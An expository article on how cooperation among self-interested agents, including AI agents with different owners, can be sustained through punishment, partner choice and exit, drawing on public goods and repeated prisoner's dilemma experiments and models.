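# Cooperation among self-interested AI agents without punishment: partner choice, exit and costly contribution

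## Costly contribution, free riders and the limits of punishment

Cooperation problems arise wherever several parties share the benefit of work but each must supply its own part of the effort. Economists and biologists have long studied these problems in people and animals. They can also arise among AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, when agents with different owners work on one task. Suppose four companies each supply an agent to clean up a database they all use. Checking an entry takes computing time, which the agent's owner pays for. An entry that was checked and found correct looks the same as one that was never opened, so it is hard to tell which agents did the work. An agent that serves only its owner does best to skip the checking and leave it to the other three. If all four agents do this, the database stays full of errors and every owner is worse off than if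 they had all done the checking.

A free rider takes a share of the common benefit but contributes little or nothing. One well-studied remedy is punishment, an act meant to lower another player's payoff, usually at some loss to the punisher. Another is the freedom to choose one's partners and to leave them. The case for preferring partner choice depends partly on how well punishment works and how much players lose by using it.

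### Two games

Researchers usually study the problem with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally, whoever paid. Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each player receives 0.4. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 on every token, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In symbols, a player who contributes g earns

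20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute their full 20, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider keeps 20 and receives 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the three full contributors earn 24 each. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, and some language models that reason at length before acting have done much the same.

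The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version. Each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs used here, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

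### What punishment achieves

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave the standard demonstration that contributions decay without punishment and recover with it. In 1996 they had 112 students at the University of Zurich play the four-player game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Some students ("Partners") stayed in one group throughout a condition, and the experimenters randomly regrouped the others ("Strangers") every round.

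In the rounds with punishment, each player saw what the other three had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten points. A point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. It cost the punisher 1 token to assign one point, 4 tokens to assign three and 30 to assign ten. Players who care only about their own money should never do this in the last round, since it buys them nothing. But then nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round either, and the same reasoning carries back to the round before, and so on to the first. On that theory the points should have made no difference. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were these:

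| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, final round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the final round without punishment, 75 percent of the Strangers and 53 percent of the Partners contributed nothing. With punishment, 82.5 percent of the Partners contributed everything they had. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat alone seems to explain part of the effect. Players assigned punishment points mostly to those who contributed less than the group average, and assigned more points the further below it someone fell. Among Partners who were punished after contributing less than everything, 89 percent contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

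The effect of punishment may be confounded with that of information, because players saw individual contributions only in the punishment rounds and otherwise saw just the group's total. In a working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report two extra sessions without punishment in which everyone saw the individual figures, and contributions were no different. They also ran sessions in which no two players met twice. People still paid to punish, although they could not profit if a free rider later contributed more.

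Contributions have also decayed without punishment outside Zurich. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments, with 1,042 participants, in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment and 73 percent of the players gave nothing at the end. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to "imperfect conditional cooperation", meaning that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. If most players aim a little below the average, the average falls every round, and this could happen even in a group with no outright free riders.

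### Why one might do without it

Punishment destroys some of the earnings that cooperation produces. If one contributor assigns three points to the lone free rider with 44 tokens, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and the punisher pays 4, so the group loses 17.2 of its 116 tokens. In the Zurich experiment, Fehr and Gächter found that group earnings in the first round were roughly 40 percent lower with punishment than without. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but Strangers did so only in the last two rounds. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a similar pattern, with low group earnings in the early rounds and a steady rise afterwards. Whether punishment raises earnings overall therefore depends on how long the group lasts, but also on many other factors. In *Integrative Experiments Identify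 How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent, so high contributions are a poor guide to whether a group is better off.

Punishing is also a contribution to a public good, and a selfish player would rather leave it to the others. Suppose a Partner spends 4 tokens on three punishment points and the free rider then raises its contribution by the average 4.6 tokens. Each member of the group receives 1.84 tokens more in the next round, including the two who spent nothing on punishment. Paying third parties to punish would give them a reason to do it, but *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found in experiments that such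 payment can reduce cooperation. Participants did not foresee this. When 399 of them could choose the conditions under which others would decide how much to share with them, the largest group, 42.5 percent, picked a paid punisher.

Punishment can also provoke retaliation. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage to the Zurich design in which players who had received points could send points back to whoever assigned them. Among strangers, a quarter of the 136 punishments led to retaliation, and contributions in the final round averaged 3.1 tokens, against 9.3 in a control session where nobody could retaliate. This was an early draft with only 36 strangers, and its figures do not fully agree. It gives a mean over all rounds of 3.77 tokens, hardly above the 3.59 without any punishment, but its three session averages of 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83 average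 5.03. The abstract of the published study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports a similar result: cooperators punished less, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without any punishment. The result may not hold where players can talk. Andrighetto and colleagues compared several treatments with fixed identities and found that communication raised contributions and earnings whether or not counter-punishment was possible.

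Some players punish people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, keeping groups together for ten rounds. A deduction point cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only those who gave less than they did. In Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who gave as much or more, and one apparent motive was revenge for points received in the previous round. Average contributions under punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, and were lower in cities where players punished contributors more (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly increase contributions. Punishment worked best largely in the kind of cities where earlier research had taken place,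 so the Zurich result looks less general than it did in 2000.

The case for punishment is stronger in groups than in pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* that defectors in a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation. In a pair, a player can already respond to a defector by defecting. *When Punishment Pays* points out that in a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, including contributors, while a fine can target one person. Any substitute for punishment in groups must also be able to single out the free rider.

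None of these experiments had AI agents as players, and the favourable results may not carry over to them, because people seem to punish partly out of anger. When Fehr and Gächter asked people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 francs when the others contributed 14 to 18, they rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. An agent built to maximise its owner's payoff need not have anything like anger. The textbook prediction that nobody pays to punish, and so nobody contributes, may therefore be more accurate for such an agent than it was for students.

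### Punishing, excluding, choosing and leaving

Exclusion, partner choice and exit are alternatives to punishing a free rider, and they are easy to confuse. Exclusion means that others bar a player from joining a group or remaining in it. Partner choice means selecting whom to interact with, based on past behaviour or other information. Exit means ending an interaction, either to find another partner or to stay alone. In the database example, the owners exclude an agent when three of them vote to drop the fourth company. An owner that checks the agents' records before joining a project is choosing partners, and one that withdraws its agent because the database is not getting any cleaner is exiting.

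Exclusion and exit need different amounts of information. To exclude the right agent, the others must know which one shirked. An agent can leave because its own results are disappointing, without knowing who was to blame. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, describes this kind of leaving as a social version of a rule that foraging animals follow: stay if things are good, otherwise go. But exit from a group is not targeted. A contributor who leaves a group of four because of one free rider also leaves two other contributors, a problem that does not arise in a pair.

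One can fairly object that all this is punishment under a milder name. With the payoffs above, a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 5 a round. If the cooperator leaves and the defector can find only other defectors, it earns 1. It loses 4 a round, just as it would under a fine of 4, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Being deserted may hurt a defector as much as a fine would, but the cooperator leaves in its own interest, because it was earning 0 and cannot do worse with a new partner. Nobody has to be angry enough, or well enough paid, to do it. Leaving also destroys nothing that the players have already earned; the defector loses the future use of somebody else's contributions. Fehr and Gächter make a related contrast with a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, in which purely selfish players who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round but the last of a prisoner's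 dilemma of known length. In the Zurich game, selfish players who know each other to be selfish never punish.

I think that reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on leaving being cheap.

A player who leaves may earn nothing while searching for a new partner, and one who stays away at a loss to itself in order to teach the other a lesson is engaging in punishment. When leaving is easy, free riders can also exploit one partner and move on to the next. Aktipis notes that movement favoured defectors in earlier models. In her own simulations, cooperators did well if they moved only after meeting a defector, but defectors still outperformed them when new partners were easy to find.

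### How much sorting cooperation needs

What leaving and choosing can achieve is assortment, the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than free riders do. A short calculation gives the amount required. Let helping cost the helper c and give the partner b, with b larger than c. A cooperator always helps, and meets another cooperator with probability p, so it earns pb − c on average. A free rider never helps, and meets a cooperator with probability q, so it earns qb. Cooperation pays better when pb − c > qb, that is, when

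p − q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap between p and q must exceed one third for cooperators to earn more than free riders. If cooperators meet each other 70 percent of the time (p) and free riders meet cooperators 30 percent of the time (q), a cooperator earns 1.1 and a free rider 0.9. If p falls to 50 percent, the cooperator earns only 0.5. Under random matching, p and q are equal, and free riders earn more however large the benefit. Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, which Aktipis gives as r > c/b, where r is the genetic relatedness of giver and receiver. Relatives who carry the same tendency to help are one of several sources of assortment.

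With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the partner does, so the threshold varies. If cooperators meet other cooperators with probability p and free riders meet cooperators with probability q, a cooperator earns 3p on average and a free rider earns 1 + 4q. Cooperators therefore earn more only if p − q exceeds (1 + q)/3. This threshold is one third when free riders never meet a cooperator, and it rises as they meet more of them. Once free riders meet cooperators half the time, cooperators cannot earn more than free riders even if they meet only each other. In the four-player public goods game, a full contributor gives up 12 tokens net and receives 8 from each contributor among the other three players. Contributors therefore earn more than free riders only if the number of other contributors in their groups is, on average, more than 1.5 higher.

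An outsider can create such a gap, as in an experiment that regrouped players according to whom they wanted as partners. Players can also create it by leaving their partners. Suppose that half of those looking for a partner are cooperators, that a pair of cooperators stays together for ten rounds, and that every other pair breaks up after one. A cooperator then spends 10 rounds in 11 with another cooperator, while a free rider spends 1 round in 2 with one. The gap is 0.41, which is enough for cooperators to do better than free riders when b = 3 and c = 1. If cooperative pairs last only four rounds, the gap shrinks to 0.30 and free riders do better again. The assumption that half the pool are cooperators is also optimistic, because cooperators who have found each other stop looking while free riders come back after every round. A cooperator looking for a partner will therefore meet more free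 riders than their share of the population would suggest.

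## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with the option to leave

The option to leave lets a cooperator get away from a defector, but it also lets a defector leave before its partner can retaliate.

Retaliation is the usual explanation of why selfish players cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Suppose two players cannot leave each other, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for every round of delay. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting whenever d is at least 0.5.

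That threat doesn't work if the defector can leave. Suppose that strangers always cooperate with each other, and that nobody knows what a new partner did before. A player can then defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner. It earns 5 in every round while the others earn 3, so at d = 0.9 its strategy is worth 50 and theirs is worth 30. Raising d does not remove this advantage. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such players "serial defectors". They think the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which might conceal their identity more easily than people can.

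*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) provides the standard economic model of this situation. In a 2008 working paper with the same title, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that a population in which everyone cooperates with strangers from the first round is never in equilibrium, meaning that some player could always gain by changing its strategy. This rules out tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) as an equilibrium, although it can sustain full cooperation between players who cannot leave each other.

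### A costly start

Cooperation becomes possible again if a new partnership is worth less than an old one. Suppose that new partners both defect for k rounds and then cooperate. If either departs from this plan, the match ends and both start again with strangers. Economists call the opening rounds a trust-building phase, although the trust comes from both players staying. Berker and Conitzer call it hazing. Some reinforcement learners have developed such a phase without being programmed to.

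Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Two players who have reached the cooperative phase can each expect R/(1 − d). A new match is worth

V = P(1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹) + dᵏR/(1 − d).

A player who defects in the cooperative phase gets T now and V from the next round on. It therefore prefers to cooperate if R/(1 − d) is at least T + dV. A new match differs from an established one only in that each of its first k rounds pays P instead of R, so the condition simplifies to

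(R − P)(d + d² + … + dᵏ) ≥ T − R.

The left side is what the player loses by starting again, and the right side is what the player gains by defecting once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both R − P and T − R equal 2, so the sum d + d² + … + dᵏ must be at least 1.

| Opening rounds of defection (k) | Smallest d that sustains cooperation | Value of a new match at d = 0.9 | Value of defecting in the cooperative phase at d = 0.9 (cooperating is worth 30) |
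|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30 | 32 |
| 1 | none below 1 | 28 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 10 | 14 |

One opening round of defection is never enough to sustain cooperation in this game, though at d = 0.9 it falls only slightly short. Two are enough if players are fairly patient. Players don't gain from any other departure from the plan either. A player who cooperates too early earns 0 instead of 1 and loses its partner, and one who leaves early only has to start again. A partner can't threaten anything worse than separation because, as Berker and Conitzer point out, the player would leave.

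The limit of 0.5 is the same as the threshold for players who cannot separate, since a trust-building phase that never ends is just permanent defection. Any phase that ends requires more patience. The phase also lowers everyone's payoffs even if nobody defects afterwards, whereas an effective threat of retaliation never has to be carried out. At d = 0.9 and k = 2, a new match is worth 26.2 instead of 30, or 13 percent less. *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2025) extends the point to symmetric two-player games in general. When players can leave and no information follows them, defection can only be deterred by low payoffs at the start of each partnership, which honest players receive too.

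The derivation assumes that matches end only when someone chooses to end them, and that players find a new partner immediately. If outside events also break up pairs, the same condition holds with d replaced by d times the probability that a pair survives the round. With d = 0.9 and a survival probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 and two opening rounds are still enough, but players now repeat them each time they lose a partner, and a new match is worth only 23.1. With a survival probability of 0.6, the product is 0.54 and even three opening rounds are not quite enough.

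Slow rematching has the opposite effect. Suppose new players find partners at once, but a player whose match has ended must wait two rounds and earns 1 in each. The wait deters defection exactly as two opening rounds would, and players whose matches never end lose nothing. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara mention older models in which unemployment disciplines workers in this way. A fee for every new start could also replace the opening rounds.

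A less obvious weakness is that each pair would gain by skipping the trust-building phase. Suppose d = 0.9 and k = 2, as before, and one pair of strangers agrees to cooperate at once while everyone else keeps to the plan. Each of them gets 30 instead of 26.2. Neither gains by defecting, which would bring 5 now and then a new match with someone who insists on the trust-building phase, for a total of 28.6. But if every pair makes the same agreement, a new match is worth 30, defecting is worth 32, and cooperation collapses. The trust-building phase is therefore a public good, much as punishing free riders is. Players who cannot communicate do not face this temptation, because a player who cooperates early alone only loses. For players who can, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider newcomers who recognise each other by a message and shorten the phase. They conclude that only the shortest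 workable phase survives, but they restrict the argument to newcomers whose arrangement is self-sustaining.

### Impatient players and mixed populations

A new partnership can also be unattractive because the new partner may be a bad one. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) studies a community in which some players care only about the present and the rest are patient enough to cooperate. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart or learn what a stranger did before. In equilibrium, partners first test each other, and they cooperate if the test succeeds. The impatient players make this cooperation possible, because a patient player who has found another patient one is reluctant to leave and risk meeting an impatient one. Too many patient players can therefore probably undermine cooperation, because they make it easier for a defector to find another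 patient partner.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara obtain a similar effect when all players have the same preferences. In one of their examples the four payoffs are 60, 55, 0 and −1, and each player survives a round with probability 0.95. In a stable mixture, nearly nine in ten of the players looking for a partner cooperate immediately, while the others defect for one round first. Two players of the same kind stay together, but a mixed pair separates after one round. Everyone earns about 54 a round on average, compared with 49.6 if all players defected for one round first and 55 under full cooperation. The risk of meeting the wrong kind of partner largely replaces the trust-building phase as a deterrent to defection, and it lowers payoffs less. But the example is favourable, because defecting on a cooperator raises a player's payoff only from 55 to 60. The stability of such mixtures is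 also less certain than it looked in 2009. Izquierdo and Izquierdo object that the definition of stability behind the result does not guarantee that a population will stay near the mixture when more successful strategies spread at the expense of less successful ones.

Cooperators may also survive alongside outright defectors. Under Out-for-Tat, the simplest rule that uses the option to leave, a player cooperates, stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. *The option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2010) shows that leaving in response to a partner's behaviour can sustain a mixture of cooperation and defection, and gives a formula for how much cooperation to expect.

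A small version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can happen. Suppose some players use Out-for-Tat and the others defect and leave after every round. Two Out-for-Tat players stay together for ten rounds on average, until an outside event separates them, and all other pairs last one round. If x is the share of Out-for-Tat players among those looking for a partner, they earn an average of 30x/(1 + 9x) a round, while defectors earn 1 + 4x. These are equal when x is 0.07 or 0.40. Out-for-Tat earns more and spreads when x is between these values, but earns less and shrinks when x is above 0.40. So x settles at 0.40, provided Out-for-Tat players make up at least 11 percent of the whole population to begin with.

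At that point they are 76 percent of the population but only 40 percent of those looking for a partner, because players in lasting pairs stop searching. Both kinds earn about 2.6 a round. In a later paper, *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) separate the effect of leaving from other mechanisms that support cooperation, and find that leaving is enough by itself.

The balance depends on which rules the players may use. A third kind of player could defect in the first round, stay if its partner stays, and cooperate after that. It would do as well as the other defectors against everyone else and better than they do against its own kind, so it would probably replace the other defectors.

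### Cheaper beginnings

With only two actions, both players have to defect in the opening rounds. If they can also cooperate partially, they give up less payoff when starting a partnership. In an example from Berker and Conitzer, two players can defect, cooperate a little or cooperate fully, and earn 4, 5 or 8 each when they choose the same action. A player who defects earns 11 if the partner cooperates a little and 14 if the partner cooperates fully. The players are very patient, so discounting hardly matters.

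Full cooperation from the second round on does not work here, because a player could earn 4 in the first round, defect for 14 in the second, and then leave for a new partner. Repeating this averages 9 per round, more than the 8 from full cooperation. Starting with two rounds of mutual defection would prevent this, because they lower each player's total payoff by 8 compared with full cooperation, while defecting on a full cooperator gains only 6. One round of defection followed by one of partial cooperation is also enough, since it lowers the total by 7. A player who defects in the partial-cooperation round and then leaves averages only 7.5.

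In general, for very patient players, what a player has already given up in a match must exceed what it could gain by defecting now, both measured against the best cooperative payoff. Berker and Conitzer prove that the best plan always consists of a finite period of lower payoffs followed by one payoff repeated forever, and that for patient enough players this repeated payoff is the highest they can both get. Finding the opening period that gives up the least payoff is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem resembles choosing coins from a fixed set of values to pay a bill with as little excess as possible. It is hard only when the payoffs are large numbers, and the paper's algorithms were fast in practice. For the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, one only needs to find the smallest k that works.

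In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) extend the analysis to games in which the two players have different roles or payoffs. The problem is again NP-hard in general, but they give a practical algorithm for the case where the players aim for the highest total payoff.

Reference letters can also shorten the trust-building phase. In the model of Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012), a letter verifies only that the partners' match reached the cooperative phase, and partners are willing to provide one even when doing so somewhat reduces their own payoff. Using such letters among AI agents would require a way to tie each letter to the agent that earned it, which is impossible under the assumptions of the models above.

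### What evolves when players can leave

All these results concern what can be stable, but a population may never reach a stable state. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates populations that start from no particular plan and compares the cooperation that evolves with and without the option to leave.

In their game, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b, whatever the partner did. After every round, outside events separated a pair with probability 1 − δ. In one set of simulations, pairs separated only in this way; in the other, either player could also end the match. All separated players were paired at random before the next round, with no information about each other. Each of the 100 players used a small program with internal states. Each state specified whether to cooperate, defect or leave,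 and the partner's last action determined the next state. The program could not start in a state that specified leaving.

From time to time, one player's program was replaced with a copy of another player's, and programs with higher payoffs in the last round were more likely to be copied. About once every 250 replacements, a program changed at random. The simulations covered values of b from 1 to 6 and of δ from 0.01 to 0.95.

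At every combination of b and δ, average cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it. Averaged over all combinations, it was 42 percent higher. Graser and colleagues acknowledge that this figure would have been larger if they had stopped b at 5 and smaller if they had extended it to 7. Even in the most favourable case with the option to leave, average cooperation reached only 78.5 percent. The result held under several other ways of generating random changes.

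Part of the explanation is assortment, meaning that cooperators spend a larger share of their rounds with cooperators than defectors do. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner later defects, one leaves, and the other stays and defects forever. Suppose each strategy in turn makes up half of a population in which the other half always defect and never leave, with b = 3 and δ = 0.8. Players who retaliate stay with whomever they meet, so they and the defectors both spend half their rounds with their own kind, and there is no assortment. Players who leave drop a defector after two rounds but keep a cooperative partner for five on average. They spend 74 percent of their rounds with their own kind, while defectors spend only 26 percent of theirs with a cooperator, a gap of 0.47.

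This makes it easier for cooperation to start. The payoff formulas in the paper imply that, in this example, cooperators who retaliate must make up 12.5 percent of the population before they earn more than defectors, while cooperators who leave need to make up only about 5 percent.

The option to leave also helps populations escape universal defection. When everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves earns no less than the others, so this strategy can become common by chance. Staying can then serve as a signal between players of a new strategy, which defects once, stays, and cooperates if the partner has stayed too. The new strategy loses nothing against partners who leave and gains when it meets its own kind. This works however low δ is, whereas without the option to leave, escape requires partnerships that last long enough. In the simulations that measured this, all at δ = 0.9,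 populations with the option to leave escaped universal defection faster on average.

Cooperation did not last in either version. When everyone cooperates, a player who has lost the ability to respond to defection does as well as the others. Such players can become common by chance, and defectors then exploit them. Populations went through this cycle repeatedly, so the 42 percent partly reflects how much time they spent in each phase.

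The simulated players in Graser and colleagues' study never made mistakes. If they had, a single accidental defection would have ended a match under a rule of leaving at the first defection. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) added errors and allowed all 162 strategies that depend only on the last round. Cooperation was again significantly higher and more robust with the option to leave, provided that outside events rarely broke up pairs. With moderate rates of error and experimentation, the classical strategies that never leave almost disappeared. This work is so far a conference abstract, but it suggests that Graser and colleagues' result does not depend on error-free play.

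### When the option to leave lowers cooperation

The option to leave never reduced average cooperation in the simulations of Graser and colleagues, but it can do so if players would otherwise have settled on the best arrangement available to them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d = 0.55, two players who cannot separate can cooperate from the first round, which is worth 6.7 to each. If they can leave, they need to defect for the first three rounds before cooperating, and a new match is worth only 3.0 to each. When d is below about 0.54, three rounds are not enough, and as d approaches 0.5, the opening period of defection becomes so long that hardly any of the value of cooperation is left.

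The simulations average over long periods that include many stretches in which nobody cooperates, and leaving shortens those stretches. The comparison at d = 0.55, by contrast, assumes that the players already follow a good plan. If a platform operator could give all agents such a plan and ensure that they kept to it, binding partners together would be better than letting them leave. Where strategies come from many independent owners who copy whatever has worked, the simulations are probably the better guide.

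Leaving is also a weak response to defectors when they are rare. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, a lone player who always defects earns 0.48 a round among cooperators who retaliate, because its partner stays and defects. It earns 1.33 among cooperators who leave, because each separation gives it a new partner to exploit. The cooperators earn 1.6, so the defector still does worse, but by a much smaller margin. For some lower values of b and δ, the margin disappears, and only the strategy that retaliates can sustain cooperation after one opening round.

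At the other extreme, leaving is pointless if the next partner is almost certain to be a defector too. In a working-paper version of the study, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) calculate that, in the same example, a cooperator does better to stay and defect than to leave only if more than 91 percent of the players looking for a partner always defect. They also prove that whenever staying to defect is better, constant defectors already earn more than both kinds of cooperator, whatever the values of b and δ. So wherever cooperation is spreading in this model, players who leave do better than those who stay to retaliate.

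Even very patient players may not cooperate much. Izquierdo and Izquierdo prove that, if partnerships are likely enough to continue, a stable convention can produce almost any average payoff between mutual defection (1 a round with the payoffs used here) and full cooperation (3 a round). A population whose members defect for fifty rounds with every new partner can be as stable as one whose members defect for only two.

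## Public goods games that players may sit out or abandon

In a group, unlike in a pair, a player who leaves to escape one free rider also leaves the contributors. But leaving also makes the group smaller, and a contributor in a smaller group may get back a larger share of what it contributes.

### The optional public goods game

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, built a model on this effect. Chance draws N players from a large population and offers each of them a place in a single public goods game. Some players abstain and earn a fixed payoff σ, whatever the others do. Those who take part either contribute one token or contribute nothing, and then share the pool equally after it has grown by a factor of r. If S players take part and n of them contribute, the payoffs are

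- rn/S for a free rider,
- rn/S − 1 for a contributor, and
- σ for an abstainer.

If only one player wants to take part, there is no game and that player also earns σ. σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so abstaining is better than joining a group of free riders and worse than joining a group of contributors. Players choose a strategy before the group is drawn, so they cannot react to who else is in it.

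With a multiplier of 3, the return on a player's own token depends on how many take part:

| Players taking part | Return on one's own token | Gain from contributing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | +0.50 |

In a group of two, even a selfish player should contribute, because contributing earns more whatever the partner does. If the partner contributes, a player earns 2 by contributing and 1.5 by free riding. If the partner free rides, the player earns 0.5 by contributing and 0 by free riding. When half of the participants are contributors and pairs form at random, contributors earn 1.25 on average and free riders 0.75. Hauert and colleagues identify this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, since contributors earn more on average even though the free rider earns more in every mixed pair.

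Contributing becomes the better choice once enough players abstain. If z is the share of abstainers in the population, the payoff formulas in the paper put a contributor's average payoff minus a free rider's at

(r/N)(1 + z + z² + … + zᴺ⁻¹) − 1 − (r − 1)zᴺ⁻¹.

The first term is the average return on the player's own token, and the 1 is the token itself. The last term removes the cases in which nobody else joins. With N = 5 and r = 3, the difference is −0.40 when nobody abstains, zero when about 46 percent abstain, and +0.20 when 80 percent do.

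This produces a cycle. Suppose σ is 1 and nearly everyone contributes. Contributors earn 2 each, but a lone free rider among four contributors earns 2.4, so free riding spreads. Once most players free ride, participants earn close to 0, so players start abstaining. When most players abstain, the few who still take part usually meet in groups of two or three, where contributors earn more than they would by free riding. Two contributors who meet earn 2 each, twice what abstainers earn, so contributing spreads. Groups then grow, and free riding becomes profitable again.

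The cycle depends on the multiplier, r, and on how players learn. Players may sometimes copy a random player who earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Under this rule, if r is above 2, the population circles endlessly around a mixture of the three strategies, which in the example is about 46 percent abstainers, 27 percent contributors and 27 percent free riders. If r is below 2, a token returns less than it cost even in a pair, so most players abstain most of the time and contributions come in short bursts. If players instead switch to the strategy that is currently best, the swings die down and the population settles at the mixture.

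### When a smaller group helps

The mechanism depends on the multiplier staying at 3 as the group shrinks. Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, point out that some researchers instead lower the multiplier as players leave, so that the return on one's own token, and therefore the severity of the dilemma, is the same at any group size. The right assumption depends on the good. If the participants divide up a benefit, such as a payment for finished work, each gets more when there are fewer of them. But in the example of the four companies sharing a database, a corrected entry is worth as much to each company when two use it as when four do. If two companies withdrew their agents, the other two would have no more reason than before to check entries.

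Smaller groups can favour contributors even when players do not choose to leave. Wardil and Amaral simulated groups of ten, drawn from a population of 100, that played for a limited number of rounds. After each round, every player had the same probability of staying, regardless of what it had done, and those who left never came back. Free riders earned more than contributors until the group size fell below roughly the multiplier, after which contributors earned more. With a limit of ten rounds, contributors did best when the probability of staying was about 0.77. At lower probabilities, the group breaks up before contributors recover their early losses, and at higher ones, the ten rounds end before the group is small enough. The paper's approximate formula implies that, at 0.77, selection favours contributors if the multiplier is above about 4.2. If nobody left, the multiplier would have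 to be above 11, which is high enough to remove the dilemma in a group of ten.

These departures were random, so contributors met other contributors no more often than free riders did. Wardil and Amaral note that if players could choose when to leave, free riders would stay to the end, because they always gain something by taking part. Only contributors would have a reason to leave.

### Average earnings

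The main objection to the optional game is that nobody gains from the public good in the long run. Over a full cycle, all three strategies earn the same on average, and abstainers always earn σ, so contributors and free riders earn σ too. In the example, σ is 1 a round, whereas everyone would earn 2 if all contributed. Players do benefit from being allowed to abstain, because free riders would take over a compulsory game and everyone would earn 0. But they would do just as well if there were no public good and they all earned σ. Hauert and colleagues accept this, and their title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place.

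Players can end up better or worse off if they interact only with their neighbours on a grid. With σ = 1, contributors survive whenever the multiplier is above 2, whereas they need about 3.9 if everyone has to take part. Above about 4.2, the abstainers disappear and contributors earn considerably more than free riders. But at low multipliers, average earnings drop below σ, so the public good leaves the population worse off than it would be without it.

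The objection is weaker when the same players meet again and can respond to each other. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) let a fixed group play indefinitely. In each round a player contributes, free rides or sits out, depending only on how many players did each of these in the previous round. Players occasionally choose the wrong action by mistake. The simulations used groups of three, which allows 59,049 such strategies. Successful strategies spread by imitation and new ones appeared at random. The cooperation rate reached about 94 percent, so players earned far more than σ. Under the same conditions, cooperation stayed low if players had to take part in every round or if they met only once.

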